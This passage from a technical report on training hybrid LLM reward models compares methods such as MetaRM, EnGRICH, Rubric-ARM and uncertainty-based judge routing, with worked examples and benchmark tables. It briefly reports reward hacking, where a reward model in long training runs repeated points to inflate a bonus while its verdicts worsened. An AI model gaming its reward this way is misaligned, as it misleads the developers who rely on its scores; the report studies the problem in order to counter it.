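3. MetaRM reads the prompt, the two answers and the model's critique, and learns to predict the reward. It has the same architecture as the reward model but outputs a number instead of text.
4. Reinforcement learning of the reward model begins. On pairs with a human critique, the reward still comes from the comparison. On the others, a wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1 plus any amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1.
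5. At each training step, MetaRM learns from the reward model's latest critiques on the human-critiqued pairs before it scores the others.

Suppose MetaRM predicts 1.4 for a critique of the warfarin answers that mentions the bleeding risk, and 1.1 for one that praises answer A's tone. If both critiques pick A, they earn those scores, so training favours the one that mentions bleeding, even though no human has written a critique of that pair.

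The updates in step 5 matter because the reward model's critiques change during training. MetaRM gradually became less accurate when the researchers stopped updating it. They measured the effect on the reward model by splitting HelpSteer3 in half, hiding the human critiques in one half, and trying different rewards there. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
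|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| MetaRM without updates | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM with updates | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| MetaRM with updates, ignoring the preference label | 55.8% | 61.4% |

MetaRM with updates did about as well as human critiques on both halves. This was an easy test of transfer because both halves came from the same dataset. Ignoring the preference label worked slightly better for Qwen but lowered Llama's RewardBench 2 score from 52.0% to 35.6%, so the label is a useful safeguard.

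The verdict-only row shows the simplest hybrid approach, which rewards critiques where human ones exist and only verdicts elsewhere. Wang and colleagues report that this did worse than rewarding only verdicts on all the data, and they attribute this to conflict between the two signals. A developer who adds detailed feedback to part of the data should therefore check that it doesn't make the model worse.

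### Results for RM-NLHF

The main experiment combined 36,255 HelpSteer3 pairs that have human critiques with about 128,000 pairs from 12 other sources that have only preference labels. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4%, 1.9 points higher than the 61.6% average of an otherwise identical model with verdict-only rewards. The paper incorrectly gives the first average as 64.8%, which would imply a gain of 3.2 points.

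Giving the bonus even when the verdict was wrong reduced the average to 62.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that outputs only a score reached 68.7%. A score-only model may still be the better choice for a developer who needs only a small, accurate reward model.

The benefit was clearer when the reward models were used to choose among another model's answers or to train a policy. On HumanEval+, a coding test, the base model solved 77.1% of problems. Using the verdict-only model to pick the best of eight attempts lowered the score to 75.0%, while using RM-NLHF raised it to 86.0%. The researchers also trained one policy with each reward model. On average, four LLM judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answers in 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy's in 39.4%, with the rest tied. The RM-NLHF policy's answers were shorter, so a bias towards longer answers doesn't explain its lead.

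The comparison with human critiques also created a new way for the model to exploit the reward. In long training runs, it started repeating the same point, which increased the bonus while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to score any repetitive critique zero.

### Keypoint-F1 in EnGRICH

MetaRM's single number can't show the reward model what its critique missed. *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, keeps that information. It uses two helper models during training:

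- A rubric generator reads the prompt and both answers and lists one to five keypoints, which are specific claims that a sound critique should make.
- A verifier labels each keypoint as matched if the critique makes the claim correctly, missing if it leaves out all or part of it, and incorrect if it contradicts it.

The paper calls the list of keypoints a rubric, although the system uses it to grade critiques rather than answers. To train the generator, Qwen3.7-Max turns each of the 12,000 human critiques into a list of keypoints. The generator learns to write such lists without seeing the critique. Qwen3.7-Max also labels examples for the verifier.

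Suppose the reward model writes this about the warfarin answers: "A is better because it warns of serious bleeding, while B approves ibuprofen. A names no other painkiller. Taking ibuprofen with food would make B's advice safe." The verifier labels the keypoints as follows:

| Keypoint | Label |
|---|---|
| A warns of serious bleeding | Matched |
| B approves ibuprofen despite the warfarin | Matched |
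| A names no safer painkiller | Matched |
| B mentions paracetamol | Missing |
| B wrongly implies that taking ibuprofen with food makes it safe | Incorrect |

If m keypoints are matched, u missing and e incorrect, then:

P = m / (m + e) = 3/4

R = m / (m + u + e) = 3/5

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e) = 6/9 = 0.667

An incorrect claim lowers the score more than a missing one. Adding the point about paracetamol would raise the score to 0.80, while correcting the false claim about food would raise it to 0.89. Deleting that claim would raise it to 0.75.

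The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λ × Keypoint-F1 for a right one. With λ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, this critique's reward is 1.33. Every keypoint has the same weight, so an error about paracetamol would count as much as the dangerous claim about food. For critical examples, a developer could give more weight to keypoints that come from hard requirements.

### Learning when every verdict is wrong

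The reward model writes eight critiques with verdicts for each pair, and training compares each critique's reward with the group average. If all eight verdicts are wrong, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair, even though such pairs may be the ones where it most needs to improve.

In such cases, *EnGRICH* picks one of the eight critiques at random and shows the reward model which keypoints that critique missed or got wrong. The model then writes a new critique and verdict, without being told which answer annotators preferred or that its earlier verdict was wrong. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the original. For example, a revision with a Keypoint-F1 of 0.667 earns 1.33 and raises the group average to 0.17, which puts it 1.17 above average and the other seven 0.17 below. Training then makes the model more likely to write the revised critique in response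 to the original prompt, without the hints.

The rubric generator also continues to train, earning a reward when its keypoints rank the eight critiques in the correct order. On pairs with a human critique, critiques with correct verdicts should rank above those with wrong ones, and the keypoints from the human critique determine the order within each group. On the other pairs, only the verdicts determine the order, so a pair provides no training signal if all eight verdicts are correct or all are wrong.

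### EnGRICH's results and the limits of transfer

The researchers trained two base models on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without. They also trained both with rival methods and tested them all on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdict-only reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF's method | 66.2% | 67.2% |
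| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH gained about 3 points over verdict-only training. RM-NLHF's method gained only 0.3 points on Qwen and lost 0.2 on Gemma. A rival team ran this version on a smaller dataset, so the settings may not have suited it, but the method's benefit evidently depends on the setup.

Removing the Keypoint-F1 reward lowered the average by about 2.2 points, and removing the guided revisions lowered it by about 1. The share of Gemma's correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques was 17.1% with the full method and 25.8% without the Keypoint-F1 reward.

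Other versions of the experiment help to show whether lessons from one dataset apply elsewhere. All the human critiques came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the seven benchmarks. The table compares accuracy on HelpSteer3 with average accuracy on the other six:

| Training | Qwen: HelpSteer3 | Qwen: other six | Gemma: HelpSteer3 | Gemma: other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only reward | 75.2% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 66.0% |
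| Keypoints only on pairs with human critiques | 76.9% | 65.6% | 77.2% | 65.7% |
| Keypoints on all pairs, generator frozen | 77.1% | 64.4% | 77.0% | 65.0% |
| Full method | 77.1% | 67.9% | 77.7% | 69.1% |

On HelpSteer3, every version with keypoints beat verdict-only training by 1.2 to 2.0 points. On the other benchmarks, keypoints from a frozen generator did not help Qwen and made Gemma worse. The criteria learned from HelpSteer3 helped on those benchmarks only when the generator kept learning during training, including from preference labels on other data.

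Using keypoints only on the pairs with human critiques improved Qwen's overall average by 1.3 points and left Gemma's almost unchanged, whereas Wang and colleagues found that a similar mixture clearly hurt performance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that HelpSteer3's critiques are broad enough to train MetaRM for other data. Their evidence is that also training MetaRM on the pairs without critiques left the reward model's average effectively unchanged, at 63.3% instead of 63.4%. However, the extra data may not have helped because it gave the same target to every critique with a correct verdict, whether or not the critique was sound.

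EnGRICH also produced a better policy. Over 100 training steps with EnGRICH, a Qwen3-4B policy improved from 84.8% to 87.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Its score fell slightly with the other two methods, to 83.7% with the verdict-only reward model and 84.1% with RM-NLHF's method.

### Learning rubrics from preference labels alone

Human critiques may be unnecessary if a model can discover good criteria from preference labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, try this with a system called Rubric-ARM. A rubric generator writes criteria from the prompt alone, and a judge uses them to compare two answers. Both start from Qwen3-8B and first learn from synthetic rubrics and judgments. After that, preference labels are the only outside feedback:

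1. With the generator frozen, the judge earns a reward when its verdict matches the label, and a smaller format reward when it addresses every criterion.
2. With the judge frozen, the generator earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the right verdict.
3. The two steps repeat with new data.

The judge learns first because an unreliable judge gives the generator noisy rewards. If the judge is right with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Training the generator first lowered average accuracy on ten measures from 74.8% to 72.4%. About three-quarters of that drop came from one measure, precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%.

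Rubric-ARM scored 74.8%, against 70.1% for the OpenRubrics models, which learned to write and apply rubrics without this reinforcement learning. It also scored higher on creative writing, which it hadn't trained on (63.2% against 60.3%). So preference labels can improve rubrics considerably once a model can write reasonable ones.

Rubric-ARM can't score a single answer on its own. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*, train a judge that scores answers separately. With plain yes-or-no verdicts, many answers get the same score, so the system uses the judge's confidence instead:

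criterion score = P(yes) − P(no)

If the judge gives one answer a 95% chance of meeting a criterion and another answer a 70% chance, the answers score 0.90 and 0.40 on that criterion, even though both verdicts are "yes". Each answer's total score is the weighted average of its criterion scores.

The judge scores each answer several times. It earns a reward for each of the preferred answer's scores that is above the other answer's average, and for each of the other answer's scores that is below the preferred answer's average. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, an average of 0.525, and the other scores 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, an average of 0.35. The judge earns a reward for seven of the eight scores, all but the preferred answer's 0.3. The rubric generator earns a reward when its criteria rank the two answers correctly, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

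Jiang and colleagues report a 3.0% improvement over strong baselines. The system depended on a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to label the judge's initial training data. The judge scores answers separately, but its reward in reinforcement learning depends only on their order, so the developer would still need graded answers to set a pass mark.

### What human critiques add

No published experiment directly compares EnGRICH with Rubric-ARM or Rubric-Arrow, and comparing scores across papers is misleading. Untrained Qwen3-4B scores 72.1% on HelpSteer3 in the EnGRICH experiments, while Xu and colleagues report 69.8% for Rubric-ARM after training two models twice that size. The test conditions must therefore differ.

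The closest evidence comes from *EnGRICH*, which compares using human critiques for 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of the same 60,000 pairs. With no critiques, the rubric generator learns only from preference labels. Benchmark accuracy and critique quality both improved with more critiques. The verifier barely improved, which suggests that an untrained model may be good enough for that role.

However, the improvement can't be credited to the human critiques alone, because each critique also let Qwen3.7-Max write keypoints and label examples. The experiment doesn't test Qwen3.7-Max writing keypoints without a human critique. If that worked equally well, the developer could save the cost of the critiques.

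Human feedback should matter most where preference labels are misleading. In the medicines project from the fifth section, annotators tended to prefer a longer, inaccurate answer to a shorter, accurate one. On such pairs, a rubric generator trained on those labels is rewarded more for the criterion "covers the topic thoroughly" than for "contains no wrong dose". An expert's critique or rubric can correct this by pointing out the wrong dose.

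But RM-NLHF and EnGRICH would both discard that correction, because they reward a critique only if its verdict matches the preference label. If the label is wrong, a critique that points out the wrong dose and picks the accurate answer earns 0, while one that praises the other answer's detail earns at least 1. The developer therefore has to correct the labels of the graded pairs first, using the hard requirements or an expert's review. The same rule applies to pairs without critiques, so suspect labels there need checking too.

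### Using only critical examples

HelpSteer3 covers many kinds of request but excludes medical, legal and financial advice. The expert feedback in a hybrid design would cover a much narrower range, perhaps mostly those three subjects. No known experiment tests whether training on such a subset could teach a reward model what to look for in routine answers. The poor results with a frozen generator suggest that the model would need to keep learning from routine preference labels too.

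Some lessons should transfer more easily than others. A model could learn from the warfarin question to check for drug interactions in general. But to criticise an answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone on lithium, it also needs the fact that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a toxic level, which a critique about warfarin doesn't contain. The model might also learn to look for dangers everywhere and criticise harmless answers, such as a list of cat names, for lacking a safety warning.

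The amount of feedback also matters. The 60,000-minute budget in the third section covered about 2,090 graded pairs with ready-made rubrics, fewer than the 3,000 in EnGRICH's smallest test with human critiques. Rubric grades do have one practical advantage because they are already divided into separate claims. If answer A warns of bleeding and answer B doesn't, the two verdicts become keypoints without a language model interpreting a paragraph of free text. The developer could start with the criteria on which the answers differ, since those explain the preference. Nobody has yet trained a system this way.

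The random slice of routine examples can show whether the criteria transfer. The rubric generator writes keypoints for these pairs, and a person checks whether the keypoints are true and include the most important faults identified in the rubric grades. EnGRICH reports a similar check on 100 pairs from HelpSteer3 and 100 from another benchmark, but GPT-5.5 did the checking and looked only for false keypoints, not missing ones.

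If the routine keypoints are poor, the developer can move some of the expert feedback from critical to routine examples. To find out whether this helps, they can train one reward model on 2,000 graded critical pairs and another on 1,000 critical and 1,000 routine pairs, then test both on new examples of each kind. They should also train a third model on preference labels alone, with the experts' grading time spent on more comparisons. At the lawyers' speeds, experts could make nearly 10,000 comparisons in the time it takes to grade 2,000 pairs.

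## Choosing the judge for each response during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes thousands of new answers that need scores. A preference model that outputs only a number is fast but makes more mistakes on answers unlike those in its training data. An LLM judge that reasons before its verdict is often more accurate but much slower. A developer can use the preference model for most answers and the judge for the rest. HyPER divided a fixed dataset between annotators before training, but in reinforcement learning the system has to choose between the preference model and the judge again at every training step, as the policy changes.

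This saves money only if the developer can tell which of the preference model's scores are unreliable. In one experiment, sending the judge the pairs least like the preference model's training data worked clearly better than sending random pairs. In another, using the gap between two scores to decide when to get a second opinion barely helped. Neither experiment used rubrics written for individual examples, so they test the routing in a hybrid design but not the rubric grading.

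### How the uncertainty router works

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combine a preference model based on Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model that acts as the judge. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, which makes six pairs. The system handles each pair as follows:

1. The preference model reads the prompt and both answers together, and predicts the difference in reward between them.
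2. It also calculates how uncertain it is, based on how far the pair is from its training data.
3. If the uncertainty is no higher than a set threshold, the system uses the predicted difference.
4. If it is higher, DeepSeek-R1 compares the answers. A win counts as a difference of 2, a loss as −2 and a tie as 0.

The system then computes each answer's advantage by averaging its differences from the other answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable.

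Suppose the policy writes three answers to the warfarin question. A advises against ibuprofen, B approves it, and C only says to ask a pharmacist. The preference model puts A ahead of C by 0.6 and C ahead of B by 0.4, but wrongly puts B ahead of A by 0.8. The advantages depend on who judges A against B:

| Judge of A against B | A minus B | A's advantage | B's advantage | C's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
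| Preference model | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.0 | +1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

A single judge call changes which answer training favours.

Both judges output differences on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the system can combine them. But every win the judge declares counts the same, whether the losing answer is slightly unclear or dangerous.

### Missing data and real disagreement

A preference model's prediction can be uncertain because the training data contains too few similar pairs (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree about which answer is better (aleatoric uncertainty). A stronger judge can help with the first kind, for example when a drug interaction is missing from the training data, but it can't remove a difference in taste, such as the one over autumn poems in the third section.

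The router uses only the epistemic kind. Xu and colleagues estimate it with a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), a final layer that compares the model's internal representation of a pair with those of its training pairs. With their settings, the uncertainty is:

u = √(1 + 10v)

Here v is a variance that shrinks as the model sees more similar pairs. In a simplified case where the similar pairs are identical and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, 40 pairs give a v of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 1.41. With 400 pairs, the uncertainty falls to 1.05. The system also divides the predicted difference by u, so an uncertain prediction counts for less even when the judge isn't called.

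The method needs only one model, unlike an ensemble. It also avoids a problem with measuring uncertainty in models that score answers one at a time. Comparisons don't fix the overall level of these scores, so two models can give the same answer very different scores even when each ranks the answers with high confidence.

In the experiments, the preference model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty. But the distance depends on how the model represents a pair. If its representation of the warfarin answers captures only that one is warm and the other blunt, the pair will look familiar, and the model can still make the confident mistake described in the third section.

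### Accuracy and time

Xu and colleagues trained the preference model on the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons and tested the router on two reward model benchmarks. RM-Bench includes many pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. For each threshold, the researchers also sent the same number of random pairs to the judge. The table shows the share of pairs sent and the resulting accuracy:

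| Threshold | RewardBench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
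| Judge only | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, judging 42.5% of the pairs, selected by uncertainty, achieved 86% of the improvement from judging them all, compared with 36% when pairs were selected at random. On RM-Bench, selecting by uncertainty achieved 69% and random selection 45%. Much of the RM-Bench gain came from mathematics and code, where the preference model alone was right only 59.5% and 54.2% of the time. A developer whose policy mostly answers questions in the preference model's strongest subjects can expect a smaller gain.

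The uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. Sending it 24.1% of RewardBench pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds in total, compared with 361 seconds for pairs chosen at random. The preference model alone took 107 seconds, and judging every pair took 1,113. So 24.1% of the calls added about 43% of the time that judging every pair would have added. Even so, uncertainty routing reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

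### Results on safety questions

At the lowest threshold, the results on safety questions were inconsistent:

| Safety questions | No judge | By uncertainty | At random | Judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.4% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| RM-Bench | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Uncertainty routing did worse than random routing on RewardBench and better on RM-Bench. The judge was only 1.7 and 0.8 points more accurate than the preference model on these questions, respectively, which left little room for any routing method to help. On each benchmark, one of the mixtures beat the judge alone, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

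The results don't show that measuring a response's distance from the training data finds dangerous answers, so on subjects where an error could do serious harm, it is safer to call the judge for every response, even when the preference model is confident.

### Effect on the policy

Xu and colleagues used the router to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts. Training with the preference model alone raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard from 24.5% to 28.1%. The win rate reached 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs went to the judge, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random. The 95% margins of error are about 2 points, so neither uncertainty routing's 1.7-point gain over the preference model alone nor its 1.3-point lead over random routing is conclusive. However, uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds tested,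 which makes a real advantage more likely.

The researchers didn't train a policy with the judge scoring every pair, so the experiment can't show how much of the judge's full benefit the router preserved.

The share of pairs above the threshold also depends on the data. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 9.0% of the policy's own pairs during training. A developer should therefore set the threshold using fresh answers from the policy.

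Each training batch contained 1,536 pairs, and about 92, 138 or 276 of them went to the judge, depending on the threshold. The service hosting DeepSeek-R1 allowed 200 requests a minute, and the paper suggests adjusting the threshold during training to stay within such a limit. But if the policy starts writing unfamiliar answers, a fixed number of calls leaves more of the doubtful scores unchecked just when the judge is most useful. A sudden rise in uncertainty may be a reason to pause training and collect new labels.

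### Why the gap between scores is a poor guide

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a simpler rule that gets a second opinion when the two highest scores are close. In this experiment, GPT-5 was the cheaper judge. It scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and the system picked the highest. For a limited share of prompts, the system could instead look up reference scores, which identified the best answer. The table shows the average quality of the chosen answers on 500 prompts when the system could consult the reference scores for a quarter of them:

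| How the system chose prompts | Average quality | Share of possible gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest gap between the top scores | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest confidence intervals | 0.808 | 26% |
| Perfect choice | 0.836 | 100% |

The gap, or margin, was nearly useless partly because it hardly varied. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and the top two scores were tied on 99% of these prompts.

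Margins also did little better than random choice on the full set of 5,000 prompts. The value of a second opinion depends on two things:

expected gain = chance that the judge is wrong × loss when it is wrong

With a larger margin, the judge was slightly less likely to be wrong, but its mistakes tended to be more serious. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Landesberg got the confidence intervals by asking GPT-5 for a range around each score that should contain the right value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 74% of the time, so GPT-5 was overconfident. But wider ranges went with more frequent and more serious mistakes, so the ranges were still useful for routing. They did almost as well on 150 held-out prompts, capturing 25% of the possible gain. Asking for the ranges roughly doubled the length of the judge's output.

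Scoring each answer five times and measuring how much the scores varied predicted the gain equally well, but took 20 calls per prompt instead of four. If the main aim is to choose better answers, rescoring only close contenders gives almost the same improvement with 7.7 calls per prompt. It raised the share of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.0%, compared with 51.4% when every answer was scored five times.

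A small margin can mean that two answers are equally good, that the judge can't tell them apart, or that its scale is too coarse. Developers can also ask the judge to report how unsure it is by giving an interval for each score. SNGP measures whether the preference model has learned from similar pairs, so it needs access to the model's training data and internal activations. Developers can use SNGP on their own preference model, but would need intervals or repeated scores for a judge they can reach only through an online service.

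No known experiment compares these measures on the same data. Xu and colleagues compared SNGP only with random choice, and Landesberg tested the selection of finished answers, not reinforcement learning. The best practical measure in the table achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

### Other ways to decide when to call a judge

A single model can also act as both judges. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to name the better answer immediately and to reason first only when it is uncertain, which means that its probabilities for "A" and "B" are close and its probabilities for other words are unusually high. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 77.6% when it always answered immediately and 84.2% when it always reasoned.

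This used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning. The reduction was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, a harder test. The first sign of doubt is a kind of margin, but the model's probabilities rarely tie as GPT-5's scores did, because they vary continuously.

A better preference model can reduce the need for a judge. Wu and colleagues report that a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which outputs only a score, reaches 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench. Xu and colleagues' router scored lower on both, even when it sent more than 40% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1. However, using a judge for every RM-Bench pair scored higher than Skywork, so a judge can still help on hard pairs.

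A router can also learn which judge to use. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, first record which of several reward models picks the right answer on labelled pairs. They then train a network to predict the most reliable model for a new pair, and update these predictions during training. The router sometimes picks a reward model whose reliability is uncertain, to test how well it judges the policy's latest answers. In their tests, this worked better than any single reward model or an ensemble.

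A developer could train such a router on the overlap sample to predict where rubric grades correct the preference model. The router could then catch the preference model's confident mistakes, if the sample includes them. The method doesn't account for the price of each reward model, so the developer would have to add a cost for calling the rubric judge.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes an option that needs no second judge, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward during training when the reward model is uncertain. This discourages the policy from exploiting scores that may be wrong, but it also penalises good answers that are unfamiliar.

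### From pairwise verdicts to rubric grades

Xu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare pairs of responses, with instructions that listed the same six general criteria for every prompt: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. It didn't use rubrics specific to each example, so the accuracy gains don't show how much such rubrics would help.

A developer could replace the judge's verdict with the difference between the two responses' rubric scores, converted to the preference scale. This would distinguish a small fault from a serious one, but routing would save fewer judge calls. If each rubric has seven criteria and the judge checks each in a separate call, an uncertain pair needs 14 calls instead of one.

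In the batch of 1,536 pairs, judging the 138 uncertain pairs would take up to 1,932 calls, while grading all 1,024 answers would take 7,168. Judging 9% of the pairs could therefore take up to 27% as many calls as grading everything, because each grade can be used for several pairs. Fewer calls are needed if many uncertain pairs share answers.

### Ignoring a misleading rubric in C2

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. *C2* tests this on 300 hard pairs with a judge based on Qwen3-8B. The judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with good rubrics and 49.3% with poor ones. The system therefore trains the judge to decide whether a rubric is helpful before using it.

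To create training examples, a model writes 16 rubrics for each labelled pair and then judges the pair with each one. A rubric counts as helpful if it leads to the right verdict and makes the model more confident in that verdict than it was without a rubric. It counts as misleading if it does the same for the wrong verdict. The system keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. One model is trained to write rubrics like the helpful ones, and the judge is trained to distinguish helpful rubrics from misleading ones. If the trained judge classifies a new rubric as misleading, the system discards it and gets a verdict without a rubric.

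When the share of good rubrics fell from 90% to 10%, an ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the *C2* judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. A weaker model benefited less and sometimes rejected useful rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the Qwen version averaged 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. It used about 2.5 times as many tokens, but it still led by about 2 points on RewardBench when the ordinary judge used the same amount of computation to take a majority vote.

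This method is risky for critical examples because it uses preference labels to decide which rubrics are helpful. In the medicines project from the fifth section, annotators often preferred a longer, inaccurate answer. A rubric that penalised the wrong dose in that answer would lead the judge to contradict the label, so the method could count the rubric as misleading. A developer should therefore allow the judge to ignore only model-written quality criteria. If the judge rejects an expert's hard requirement, a person should review the case.

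*C2* also writes a new rubric for each pair of answers. With four answers to a prompt, comparing every pair could require six rubrics.

### Combining rubric, code and overall scores

Reusing one rubric for every answer to a prompt avoids that cost. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, have GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each prompt before training. Another model turns any exact requirements, such as a word limit, into small programs. During training, each answer gets up to three scores:

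- The rubric score, R, is the weighted average of the judge's verdicts, with 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "part" and 0 for "no".
- The overall score, G, is the judge's mark out of 10 for the whole answer, divided by 10.
- The code score, C, is the share of the programs' checks that the answer passes.

The reward is:

reward = (R + C + αG) / (2 + α)

If the prompt has no requirements that code can check, the formula becomes (R + αG) / (1 + α). The weight α is 1 when the system ranks existing answers. During reinforcement learning, α falls steadily because the researchers expect specific requirements to matter more as the answers improve. They didn't test other schedules.

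On RewardBench 2, the judge scored 77.0% with rubrics alone, 80.0% with overall marks alone and 84.7% with both. Adding the code checks raised this to 85.1%, with most of the gain on questions about precise instructions. On safety, it scored 84.1% with rubrics alone, 90.5% with overall marks alone and 92.2% with both. The overall mark also made rubric quality less important. Replacing GPT-5 with an open-weight rubric writer lowered the result by 2.0 points when the judge used rubrics alone, but by only 0.6 when it used all three scores.

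The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with different rewards. IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions, and WritingBench tests its writing:

| Reward during training | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork preference model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric score only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall scores | 65.7 | 58.4 |
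| Rubric, overall and code scores | 69.2 | 59.3 |

For writing, the preference model worked about as well as the rubrics. It didn't improve the IFEval score, but it raised the score on IFBench, another test of following instructions, from 13.4 to 17.9. Combining the rubric, overall and code scores raised the IFBench score to 21.3. These results give some support to choosing the judge by prompt type, with the preference model for ordinary writing and rubrics or code for prompts with several exact requirements. The code score had a large effect on IFEval partly because IFEval tests requirements that code can check.

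Weng and colleagues apply every available score to every answer, so their system doesn't use routing to reduce judge calls. Averaging can also hide a serious conflict between scores, and they acknowledge that their formula doesn't resolve this. For example, a dangerous answer to the warfarin question might score 0.69 on the rubric and get an overall mark of 9, while a safer one scores 0.76 and gets a 7. With α at 1 and no code checks, the dangerous answer gets a reward of 0.80 and the safer one only 0.73. If the developer multiplies the total by 0.2 whenever an answer fails a hard requirement, the dangerous answer's reward falls to 0.16.

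A large gap between the rubric and overall scores could also be a reason to call a stronger judge, although no known experiment tests this. This rule would suit critical prompts that already get rubric grades, because the gap appears only after the cheaper judge has graded the answer. For routine prompts, the developer could call the judge when responses are far from the preference model's training data, and also send it a few random familiar pairs to look for mistakes the preference model makes with confidence.

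## Testing the finished reward model and finding its faults

A developer deciding whether to use a trained hybrid reward model can rule out a weak one with a public benchmark, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good policy. The most reliable test is to build alternative reward models on the same budget, train policies with the hybrid and with each alternative, and have people compare the policies' answers. The developer also has to watch for reward hacking, which several experiments have found in policies trained with rubric rewards.

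### Four reward models at equal cost

With the 60,000 minutes of annotators' time from the third section, and rubrics already available, the developer can afford any one of these:

| Reward model | Pairs compared | Pairs graded by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 31,250 | 0 |
| Rubrics only | 0 | 6,340 |
| Hybrid, critical examples graded | 20,900 | 2,090 |
| Hybrid, random examples graded | 20,900 | 2,090 |

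The first baseline shows whether rubric grades are worth their price, and the second shows whether preference comparisons add anything to them. The random hybrid shows whether grading the critical examples works better than grading 2,090 pairs chosen at random.

An equal-cost test has to count everything spent on each model. For the hybrid, that includes calls to an LLM judge during policy training and, if choosing examples requires comparing each pair twice, the time for the second comparison. At about $200 an hour, the rate for JudgmentBench's lawyers, $10,000 of judge calls would pay for 50 hours of work, enough for about 1,560 more comparisons in the preferences-only model. All four should start from the same language model and get the same number of tuning attempts.

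Before training, the developer sets aside 500 critical and 500 routine pairs, using the hybrid's selection rule to sort them. Experts who labelled none of the training data decide which answer in each pair is better. If two reward models disagree on 15% of the 500 pairs in a group, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

An evaluation should report results for critical and routine pairs separately. In the third section's example, critical pairs made up 8.6% of the data. If the hybrid gained 10 points on those and lost 1 point on the rest, the overall average would hardly change.

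### Training and judging the policies

The developer then trains policies with each reward model, using the same starting model, prompts and number of steps. Three runs per reward model give some idea of how much the results vary by chance. The developer should save checkpoints, because quality can peak long before training ends.

The judges should not have seen the rubric grades or the preference labels. They compare the hybrid policy's answers with each rival's, without knowing which policy produced which. With 400 critical and 400 routine prompts and three rivals, this takes 2,400 comparisons, or about 77 hours at the lawyers' median speed. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points. Since longer answers swayed the lawyers in JudgmentBench, the developer should also report the win rate separately for pairs where the hybrid's answer is shorter.

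A specialist should separately check the critical answers for dangerous errors, which a win rate can hide. If 400 answers contain none, the true rate of such errors is probably below 0.75%.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
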